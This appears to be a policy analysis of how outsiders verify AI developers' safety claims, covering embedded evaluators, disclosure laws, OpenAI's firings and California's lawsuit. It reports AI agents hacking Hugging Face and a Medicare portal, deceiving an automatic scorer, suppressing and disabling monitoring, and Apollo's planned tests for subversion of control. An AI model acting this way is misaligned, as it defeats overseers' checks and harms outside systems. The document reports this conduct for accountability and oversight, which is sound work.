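| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety case documents and some researchers | Six weeks; no public results on internal-only models; a further eight weeks or so intended for early 2027 |
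| Goodfire | Analyse models' internal workings to monitor and debug training | Researchers work inside OpenAI and use Goodfire's own analysis software | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience, though Goodfire will also publish findings |

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model from partway through training. With a series of checkpoints, an assessor can find out when a behaviour first appeared, which nobody could do from the finished model alone.

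METR has the most freedom within its subject, because it sets its own priorities and can run new experiments to follow up on its findings. But OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the scope is narrower than the survey of misalignment METR had proposed. If METR found nothing wrong in the largest run, readers would still know little about OpenAI's other runs, including any that are smaller but riskier.

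Goodfire's work could make models safer, but it is closer to supplementing OpenAI's own team than to verifying the company's claims. thezvi thought it looked a lot like contract work and pointed out that none of the four assignments is to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. An assessor might therefore find a broken commitment only by chance.

### Apollo's four claims and its rules of evidence

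Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside OpenAI. They are looking for subversion, by which Apollo means a model's attempts to undermine the methods its developer uses to align or control it, or to do the same to a later model. The team will test four claims:

- training did not give models an incentive for subversion;
- strong tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke it, do not bring out subversion;
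- models have not attempted subversion during internal use;
- if a model were planning subversion, monitors could detect its reasoning.

The other claims depend partly on the last one, because a clean search of the training and internal records is much weaker evidence if a model can plan subversion without leaving readable signs of it. Apollo will report on training incentives first and cover the other three claims in a second report, so readers of the first report won't yet know how far to trust the reasoning it relies on.

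The third claim, that something never happened, is subject to the completeness problem, and Apollo can test it only for the models and dates in its agreement. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a report by TechCrunch, OpenAI may withhold material if supplying it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold data just because it might make the company look bad. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a refusal was for a permitted reason or the forbidden one, so Apollo's right to report which questions it couldn't assess is an important protection.

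Apollo also can't publish information from its conversations with employees unless OpenAI attests to it in writing or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week in October. If Apollo finds the gap in the monitor's logs, it can report the gap, though OpenAI has the right to redact confidential details. If there are no logs, Apollo has to ask OpenAI to attest to the fact. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but it can't publish what the engineer said.

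The reason for this rule is fair. Employees can be mistaken, and a company shouldn't have to answer for every casual remark. An attestation also puts the company on record, which makes a deliberate lie riskier. But the rule gives OpenAI some control over the facts that aren't recorded anywhere else, and even an honest attestation can be wrong, as one about OpenAI's graders would have been.

### Anthropic and Accenture

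Anthropic promised embedded evaluators in an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 12 September, and chose the consulting company Accenture six days later. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work. Faculty will evaluate models, try to make them misbehave, assess their alignment, and test their safeguards.

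As described, the evaluators' role is much broader than any in OpenAI's agreements. They are to have access comparable to an employee's, observe models during training, follow decisions about building and releasing them, and speak directly to staff. Anthropic says this will let evaluators verify that it keeps its safety commitments, a job that thezvi found missing at OpenAI.

These are still plans. Anthropic acknowledged that many details were unsettled and that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership* adds that Anthropic can bring in other evaluators and Accenture can work for other developers. OpenAI published narrower terms in more detail, including some unflattering restrictions. Ranking Anthropic higher would be premature until it publishes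 comparable rules on redactions and access, or Faculty publishes a report.

### Who pays, and who has other business

On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter calling for evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, the researchers set three minimum conditions: frontier AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator, an evaluator should do no other significant business with them, and no payment or reward should depend on what it finds.

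Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work. The letter's rule on payment allows this unless the amount depends on the findings. Still, Accenture, like any paid auditor, may want to be hired again. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. Anthropic agrees that the money should eventually come from a shared fund or from governments, and says it is paying now because the work is urgent.

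The rule on other business could be more of a problem. Accenture helps companies and governments deploy AI. Anthropic presents this experience as an advantage, and it may be one, since Accenture knows how large organisations use these systems. But because Accenture makes money from deploying AI, it also benefits when customers believe the leading models are safe. Whether it meets the letter's condition depends on how much other business it does with Anthropic and other frontier developers.

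Goodfire's independence from OpenAI is open to a similar question. thezvi cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence. But an assessor that knows a company might offer to buy it has a reason to stay on good terms with that company.

METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, and Anthropic was in talks with it about embedded work that METR would fund. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, doubt METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Funding rules can't fully address this concern, because friendships and shared beliefs can also bias people. But the ties don't show that any particular METR finding is wrong. Checking whether METR's evidence supports its conclusions is a better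 test, and it is easier if developers let METR publish the evidence.

The letter's three conditions also don't include access, so an evaluator could meet all of them and still see almost nothing. An evaluator with full access could also depend on the developer for its income.

### Whether OpenAI kept Sam Altman's promise

On 12 September, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman pledged to match Anthropic's offer. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that he had promised evaluators "employee-like access" and that many safety researchers thought the November terms fell far short. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't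 approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to other employees and have a process for getting statements from OpenAI about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's assurance work, described the access as deep and said it covers the tools and models most important for checking key safety claims. ITPro reported that OpenAI also presented the agreements as supporting its commitments under a White House accord.

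The critics are right that the current access falls short of the employee-like access pledged. An employee doesn't normally work from a list of approved colleagues or lose access after six weeks. OpenAI's reply is a reasonable defence of starting small, but it doesn't close this gap. The gap may not matter much for some of the work, since METR can study a training run from its records without reading Slack. It matters far more for finding out what managers knew or whether staff followed a policy.

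The restrictions on conversations also came at a bad time, as OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, at the start of October. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes a post in which he wrote that the company told him, without giving details, that he had lost his job because of how he communicated with METR.

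OpenAI denies that it punished anyone for raising safety concerns. Its 9 October statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, says that the three researchers broke clear rules on handling sensitive information and that the company remained committed to embedding outside assessors. The November agreements support the claim about assessors. Outsiders can't judge whether the researchers broke the rules without the findings of OpenAI's internal investigation, which it has not published.

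Whichever side is right, the dismissals could make the next investigation harder. Wijk and colleagues relied on OpenAI researchers to explain how the data had been put together and to help find what was missing. An employee who saw a colleague lose his job over his contacts with METR may answer an assessor's questions but volunteer nothing else.

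## Disclosure laws, subpoenas and testimony from staff

A developer can turn down an outside assessor or limit what the assessor sees, but it has much less choice when a law requires it to file a report or a state official sends it a subpoena (a legal order to hand over information). It also can't fully control what employees say after they leave.

### What SB 53 requires in California

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it as the first state law aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of the most advanced AI models. According to the text in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), the law applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the duties fall only on large developers, those with annual revenue above $500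 million.

A large developer must write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must explain, among other things, how the company decides whether a model is dangerous, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it manages the risks of using its models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. When the company releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators were involved, which it can do in a system card.

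These duties concern only catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The law does not cover an agent that deletes a customer's files, even if the developer's description of its sandbox was misleading.

Companies may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the full text for five years. Readers learn more about redactions under this rule than they did from METR and Redwood's study of OpenAI's monitoring, because the two organizations could not independently disclose redactions. But the company makes the redactions itself, and the law doesn't require anyone outside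 the company to compare the published version with the full text.

SB 53 also prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how they manage it, or whether they follow their framework. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Legislators had reduced this maximum from $10 million, according to a California Assembly analysis. The current maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large.

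Legislators also exempted statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time. A researcher who honestly and reasonably said that OpenAI's graders never saw the chain of thought would therefore have been wrong without breaking the law. The rule can deter lies, but it protects readers less against mistakes.

A company's duty to comply with its framework is only as strong as the framework, which the company can rewrite. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy, which had contained its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. An assessor who had confirmed in January that Anthropic was complying with its policy would have had to start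 again in March with different promises. A company that materially changes the framework SB 53 requires must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This lets readers see the change, but the law doesn't stop the company from weakening its promises.

Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) calls the law, SB 53, "foundational but limited" and asks whether disclosure is enough to deal with catastrophic risk. The main limitation for verification is that SB 53 makes companies describe how they use outside assessors but doesn't require an audit.

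### Europe, New York, Illinois and the White House

The European Union's AI Act has a voluntary code of practice that sets out one way to comply with the Act's rules for general-purpose models. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) quotes the code's requirement that a company report how it uses each model, including to develop or oversee other models. Companies send these reports to the European Commission's AI Office and publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

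New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and resembles SB 53. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office said that companies would have 72 hours to report a safety incident and that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services would oversee them.

| Law | What the public sees | What only officials see | Maximum penalty for a false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
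| California's SB 53 | Safety framework; summaries of risk assessments for released models | Incident reports within 15 days; summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Summaries, where necessary | Reports on each model; serious incidents within 2 to 15 days | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for misleading answers to the Commission |
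| New York's RAISE Act | Safety framework | Incident reports within 72 hours; summaries of risks from internal use every three months | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The penalties in Europe and California differ greatly. In Europe, a company with a turnover of €10 billion could have to pay €300 million for misleading the Commission. California's rule is broader, however, because it covers statements to anyone, while the European rule covers only answers to officials.

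Illinois' SB 315 requires annual audits, which SB 53 does not, but only from 2028. The audits' value will depend on how much the auditors can see and who chooses them.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord of 29 September 2026 with President Trump. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that the accord also covers outside auditors, along with internal controls, but is voluntary and legally unenforceable. CursDeGuvernare's *Un angajat OpenAI responsabil de siguranța chatboților demisionează*, a Romanian news article, also calls it non-binding. A company could abandon the accord without penalty. Falsely telling customers that it was following the accord would be riskier, since ordinary laws against deception would apply.

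### Which duties cover agents inside a company

SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report on a model only when it deploys the model, which means making it available to others. OpenAI didn't intend to release the internal model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, or the one that broke into the Medicare portal, so the law wouldn't have required a report on either.

Developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Legislators removed these assessments from the bill's public disclosure requirements, according to the California Assembly's analysis, and the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. Outsiders can therefore read the part of a framework that covers internal use, but not the main evidence that the company follows it.

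None of these laws covers much engineering practice. SB 53 doesn't require a developer to publish its agents' network rules, the share of actions that people approve, or the settings on employees' laptops. Its ban on false statements could apply to an engineering post, but only to statements about catastrophic risk. "Our training clusters cannot reach the internet" might qualify, but Anthropic's claim that people approve 93% of permission prompts almost certainly wouldn't.

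The incident rules also have gaps. SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which require actual harm, such as a death or an injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

It is unclear whether the Hugging Face attack meets this definition. Nobody died, and the outside investigators found that the agents were trying to deceive an automatic scorer. Lawyers could argue over whether a scorer counts as part of the developer's monitoring, and whether a hacking test is designed to provoke deception. The Medicare breach fits the definition even less well. OpenAI may therefore have had no duty under SB 53 to report either incident.

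The 15-day limit also runs from the day the developer discovers the incident, so a company that rarely checks its logs will have less to report. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, notes that members of the public can file reports too. This helps when an agent damages someone else's system, if the victim notices and can tell whose agent it was. From 2027, the state will publish an annual report on incidents, but the figures will be anonymous and combined, so nobody could use them to check a particular company's account.

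### What developers could report about internal use

Neither SB 53 nor the European code specifies which facts about internal use a developer should disclose. Charnock and colleagues propose a list of such facts and give examples of what companies might fear from each kind of disclosure.

| Subject | Example of a question | What the company might fear |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How do internal models differ from public ones, for instance at hacking? | Rivals learn about a new model early |
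| Use | How long do agents work without a person steering them? | Bad publicity, or attention from regulators |
| Safeguards | Has the company tested whether a model can fool its monitors? | Attackers learn about weaknesses |
| Governance | Which uses does the company forbid, and who has access? | Readers see that its procedures are poor |

They would start with four disclosures: which worrying behaviours the company monitors and how it plans to respond, how internal models differ from public ones, what safeguards are in place, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. The last is the most useful for verification because an auditor could compare the number with the company's records, whereas a company could answer the question about safeguards with general reassurances.

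Charnock and colleagues favour a separate report every 90 days, or sooner if internal use changes significantly. System cards appear only when a company releases a model, and much internal use is unrelated to any release. Charnock and colleagues also discuss a proposal by Delaney and colleagues (2026) that developers update their reports whenever a change invalidates a published safety case, with longer updates for larger increases in risk. This would save work in quiet periods, but it relies on the company to notice that its safety case no longer holds.

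The proposal may also miss the setting in which the worst incidents of 2026 occurred. It covers models that do important work inside a company, such as research, programming or testing other models, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while they were being tested themselves. A model being tested might not count as internally deployed, although it can be just as dangerous if the sandbox fails. A reporting rule would work better if it explicitly covered models in training and evaluation.

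Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders can't easily verify these reports, but think companies have little incentive to mislead because a written record could later be used against them. This is probably too optimistic about confidential reports, since few people would be able to notice a contradiction. As an example of a stronger check, the paper describes how METR assessed the risks of internal deployment at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together in 2026, and was allowed to examine the strongest models they had in-house.

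### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and its law on public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a whole community. Bonta's lawyers make their allegations "based on information and belief", so they don't claim first-hand knowledge. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* stresses that no court has ruled on any of the allegations.

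Bonta mainly alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety. The company had said that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in sandboxes secure enough to contain them. Bonta alleges that it broke its internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. OpenAI conceded part of this in its August report, which describes warnings in May and June that didn't lead the company to stop testing. But the court will have to compare each assurance, including its date and scope, with the conditions at the time.

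Bonta also alleges that OpenAI acted "knowingly". This is harder to establish, because OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incidents didn't know about the agents' message board.

At least one detail in the complaint needs checking too. Bonta writes that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. In its own report, OpenAI says it had noticed suspicious activity a day before connecting it with Hugging Face's public announcement. Dated alerts from OpenAI's systems would show how much its own monitoring contributed to the discovery.

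According to the complaint, OpenAI recently told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. When OpenAI introduced its rules for reporting misalignment in September, it published six cases. If Bonta's number is right, the public had seen only a small part of the total.

IBTimes UK cautions that OpenAI reported the 80 incidents itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta's description of the Hugging Face attack as "only one of 80 known incidents", quoted in Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*, could wrongly suggest that the others were comparable. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it had found no other incident as severe. That could be true even if all 80 happened, because an agent that briefly reached a forbidden website might count as an incident. To interpret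 the total, readers would need OpenAI's definition of losing control, the period covered, and a list of the cases with their severity.

### The dispute over the subpoena

California Attorney General Bonta served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued about seven weeks later. He complains that OpenAI had supplied little except public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and had refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

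OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it briefed Bonta's office several times. These accounts don't necessarily conflict, since a company can give many briefings and hand over few records. Records are usually better evidence, because the company decides what goes into a briefing. But seven weeks isn't long for a large company to search its files, and lawyers often negotiate over what a subpoena covers. The subpoena and the letters that followed would show whether OpenAI was refusing, objecting or just slow.

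In a longer reply to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He also pointed to the company's published reports, stronger safeguards and new disclosure rules. Other companies' failures may bear on whether California is treating OpenAI fairly, but they can't show whether OpenAI's assurances were accurate. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that Bonta said in September he was also examining Anthropic.

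The lawsuit could produce better evidence than the complaint contains. In discovery, each side can demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that this could generate a fuller account of what happened. But the two sides could settle before a trial, and courts often let companies keep sensitive documents secret. Fifteen other states have demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the Hugging Face incident, which should make it harder for evidence to disappear. The Federal Trade Commission is also investigating the industry, though Myrow warned that its investigations can take years.

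The financial penalties might be small. Bonta is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000. It would be much larger if the court counted every customer a misleading statement reached. Bonta also wants the court to order OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and to change how it tests its models, and either order could cost the company far more.

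Some lawsuits add no new evidence. Four days before Bonta sued, four campaign groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same Unfair Competition Law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with a list of incidents, including a false report that an AI agent sent to the Philadelphia police. It cites news articles for these incidents, so it doesn't independently confirm what the articles reported.

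### What former staff can establish

David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with its major launches. He resigned after three and a half years at the company, and The Atlantic published his essay *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken* on 3 October 2026. Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'* reports that he oversaw the reports for 12 launches and helped draft OpenAI's safety framework.

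Someone in that job could know things that readers of a system card can't see, such as which test results were left out, how long staff had to write it, and whether managers asked for changes. But the criticisms that journalists quoted from the essay are more general. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes Robinson as saying that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" and isn't careful enough. According to CursDeGuvernare, he also argued that OpenAI's habit of fixing problems as they appear guarantees periodic failures, which grow as models become more capable.

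None of these criticisms identifies a false statement in a system card. They are good evidence that an experienced insider thought the company's approach was unsafe, but weak evidence about whether the reports were accurate. Robinson was also responsible for the reports, which would have given him a reason not to mention a false statement.

He also wrote that he never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping aircraft flying safely or running nuclear reactors without a meltdown. His account is good evidence of whom he met, but such people could have worked in parts of the company he didn't know. Personnel records would be better evidence. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when necessary and is expanding its work with outside evaluators, but it didn't say whether it employs such experts.

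Some readers questioned the motives of people who resign in this way. 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), a Chinese article about the essay, reports a suggestion that they should have to disclose how many shares they hold and have sold. This would be useful because criticism is more credible from someone who still owns shares, and so could lose money by damaging the company, than from someone who has sold them all. But disclosure could not show whether a particular claim was true.

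A series of critical resignations is also a poor guide to what most employees think, because satisfied employees rarely explain publicly why they stay. Boeing's internal surveys were more informative about pressure from management because they included employees who had stayed. Insiders also sometimes make predictions rather than describe what they saw. Bonta's complaint quotes current and former OpenAI employees on the risk of a catastrophic loss of control "in the very near term". They may be well placed to judge that risk, but a court can't check their prediction against records.

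Testimony is more useful when it describes a particular practice. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reports that METR and similar organisations told Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they are testing, or on written instructions to restrain them. An auditor could check this at each company. Similarly, if a former employee said that managers had removed a bad result from a system card, an investigator could ask for the earlier drafts, using the employee's memory mostly as a guide to the right documents.

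### How the law protects employees who speak up

According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, Bonta's office has asked anyone with relevant information to contact it. SB 53 protects some employees who might come forward. If an employee works on the risk of critical safety incidents, the developer may not punish them for reporting a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger arising from catastrophic risk. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe the report and must make it to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate.

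Legislators removed contractors from SB 53's whistleblower protection, and it doesn't cover most engineers who build agents because safety isn't their job. It also doesn't cover disclosures to journalists or private assessors, so it wouldn't protect an employee who wrote an article for The Atlantic or sent METR information without the company's permission, though other laws might.

OpenAI dismissed three researchers in the autumn for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Joshua Achiam, who had left OpenAI in July, argued that the company should explain what kind of information they had mishandled, according to 爱范儿. He was right, because outsiders would judge an employee who leaked a valuable training method very differently from one who warned an assessor that a monitor wasn't working. The recipient matters too, since the same warning could have been protected if it had gone to the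 attorney general.

The public will learn little from the protected reports. They are exempt from California's public records law, and starting in 2027 the attorney general will publish only anonymous, combined information about them. Secrecy may encourage frightened employees to come forward, but it also means their reports can correct a developer's public account only if officials act on them.

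### Whether disclosure helps attackers and rivals

Developers often argue that publishing details of their safeguards would help attackers find weaknesses and let rivals copy their methods. Charnock and colleagues accept part of this argument. A description of how a company trains its models to behave well would reveal few specific weaknesses, but a description of its monitors might help someone avoid them. If a company revealed that it had moved much of its computing power to internal research, competitors might also learn its plans or speed up their own work.

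One proposal is to give different readers different amounts of detail. The public could get summaries and rounded figures, sometimes after a delay, while regulators and trusted assessors would receive the rest in confidence. Giving outsiders access can also improve security. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

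The security argument is convincing for some details and weak for many others. Attackers could gain little from knowing the number of incidents last quarter or the share of training changes that a person reviewed. OpenAI could publish how many websites its Codex agents may reach without identifying any of them. Charnock and colleagues also discuss the fear that disclosure would reveal poor practices. They admit that confidential reports can't remove it entirely, because the regulator may still object, but objecting to poor practices is part of a regulator's job.

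The drawback of confidential disclosure is that the public has to trust the officials who receive it. Californians can't tell whether anyone reads the quarterly summaries carefully or asks follow-up questions. The state could reduce this problem by publishing how many summaries it received and how often it asked for more information, which would reveal nothing about any company's safeguards.

### Whether lawsuits make developers say less

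Plaintiffs can also use candid reports against the companies that publish them. According to the Associated Press, Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's disclosure that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* reports that Florida's lawyers, in a separate case about ChatGPT, quoted an admission by OpenAI about the behaviour of its model GPT-4o. Company lawyers who see these quotations might well advise engineers to write less in future reports.

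A commenter on the LessWrong post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* raises a similar objection to the ban on false statements, arguing that if a company can get into trouble for what it says about catastrophic risk, its safest course is to say nothing. Charnock and colleagues note a worse possibility, that companies might avoid examining their own practices too closely so that they have nothing unfavourable to disclose.

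The law requires developers to disclose some information. A large developer in California has to publish a framework, though honest, reasonable mistakes are exempt from the ban on false statements. Silence also gives limited protection in court, because the other side can demand the internal records that a candid report would have summarised, and a company that had kept quiet about a serious incident would then have to explain why.

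In California's case, Bonta calls OpenAI's assurances deceptive and uses the company's admissions to argue that those assurances were false. The complaint therefore gives companies at least as much reason to stop overstating their safeguards as to stop reporting failures.

There is little sign so far that OpenAI is disclosing less. It announced its agreements with four outside assessors on the day Bonta sued, and published a new account of its safety measures two days later. But it is too soon to judge, and both publications were favourable to the company. A better test will be whether its next incident reports are as detailed as the one on Hugging Face.

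The objection is strongest for voluntary accounts, which include nearly all engineering posts. No law requires a developer to admit that its sandbox had a flaw, and a plaintiff can use any admission against it. Legislators could reduce this risk without excusing misconduct. In US aviation, a pilot can report a safety problem to a confidential system run by NASA, and the regulator can't use the report to punish the pilot unless it concerns an accident or a crime. A similar rule for AI could bar penalties based on a prompt and complete incident report. It should protect only the report and leave the underlying logs and messages available to investigators. Otherwise, companies could shield an incident from the courts by reporting it first.
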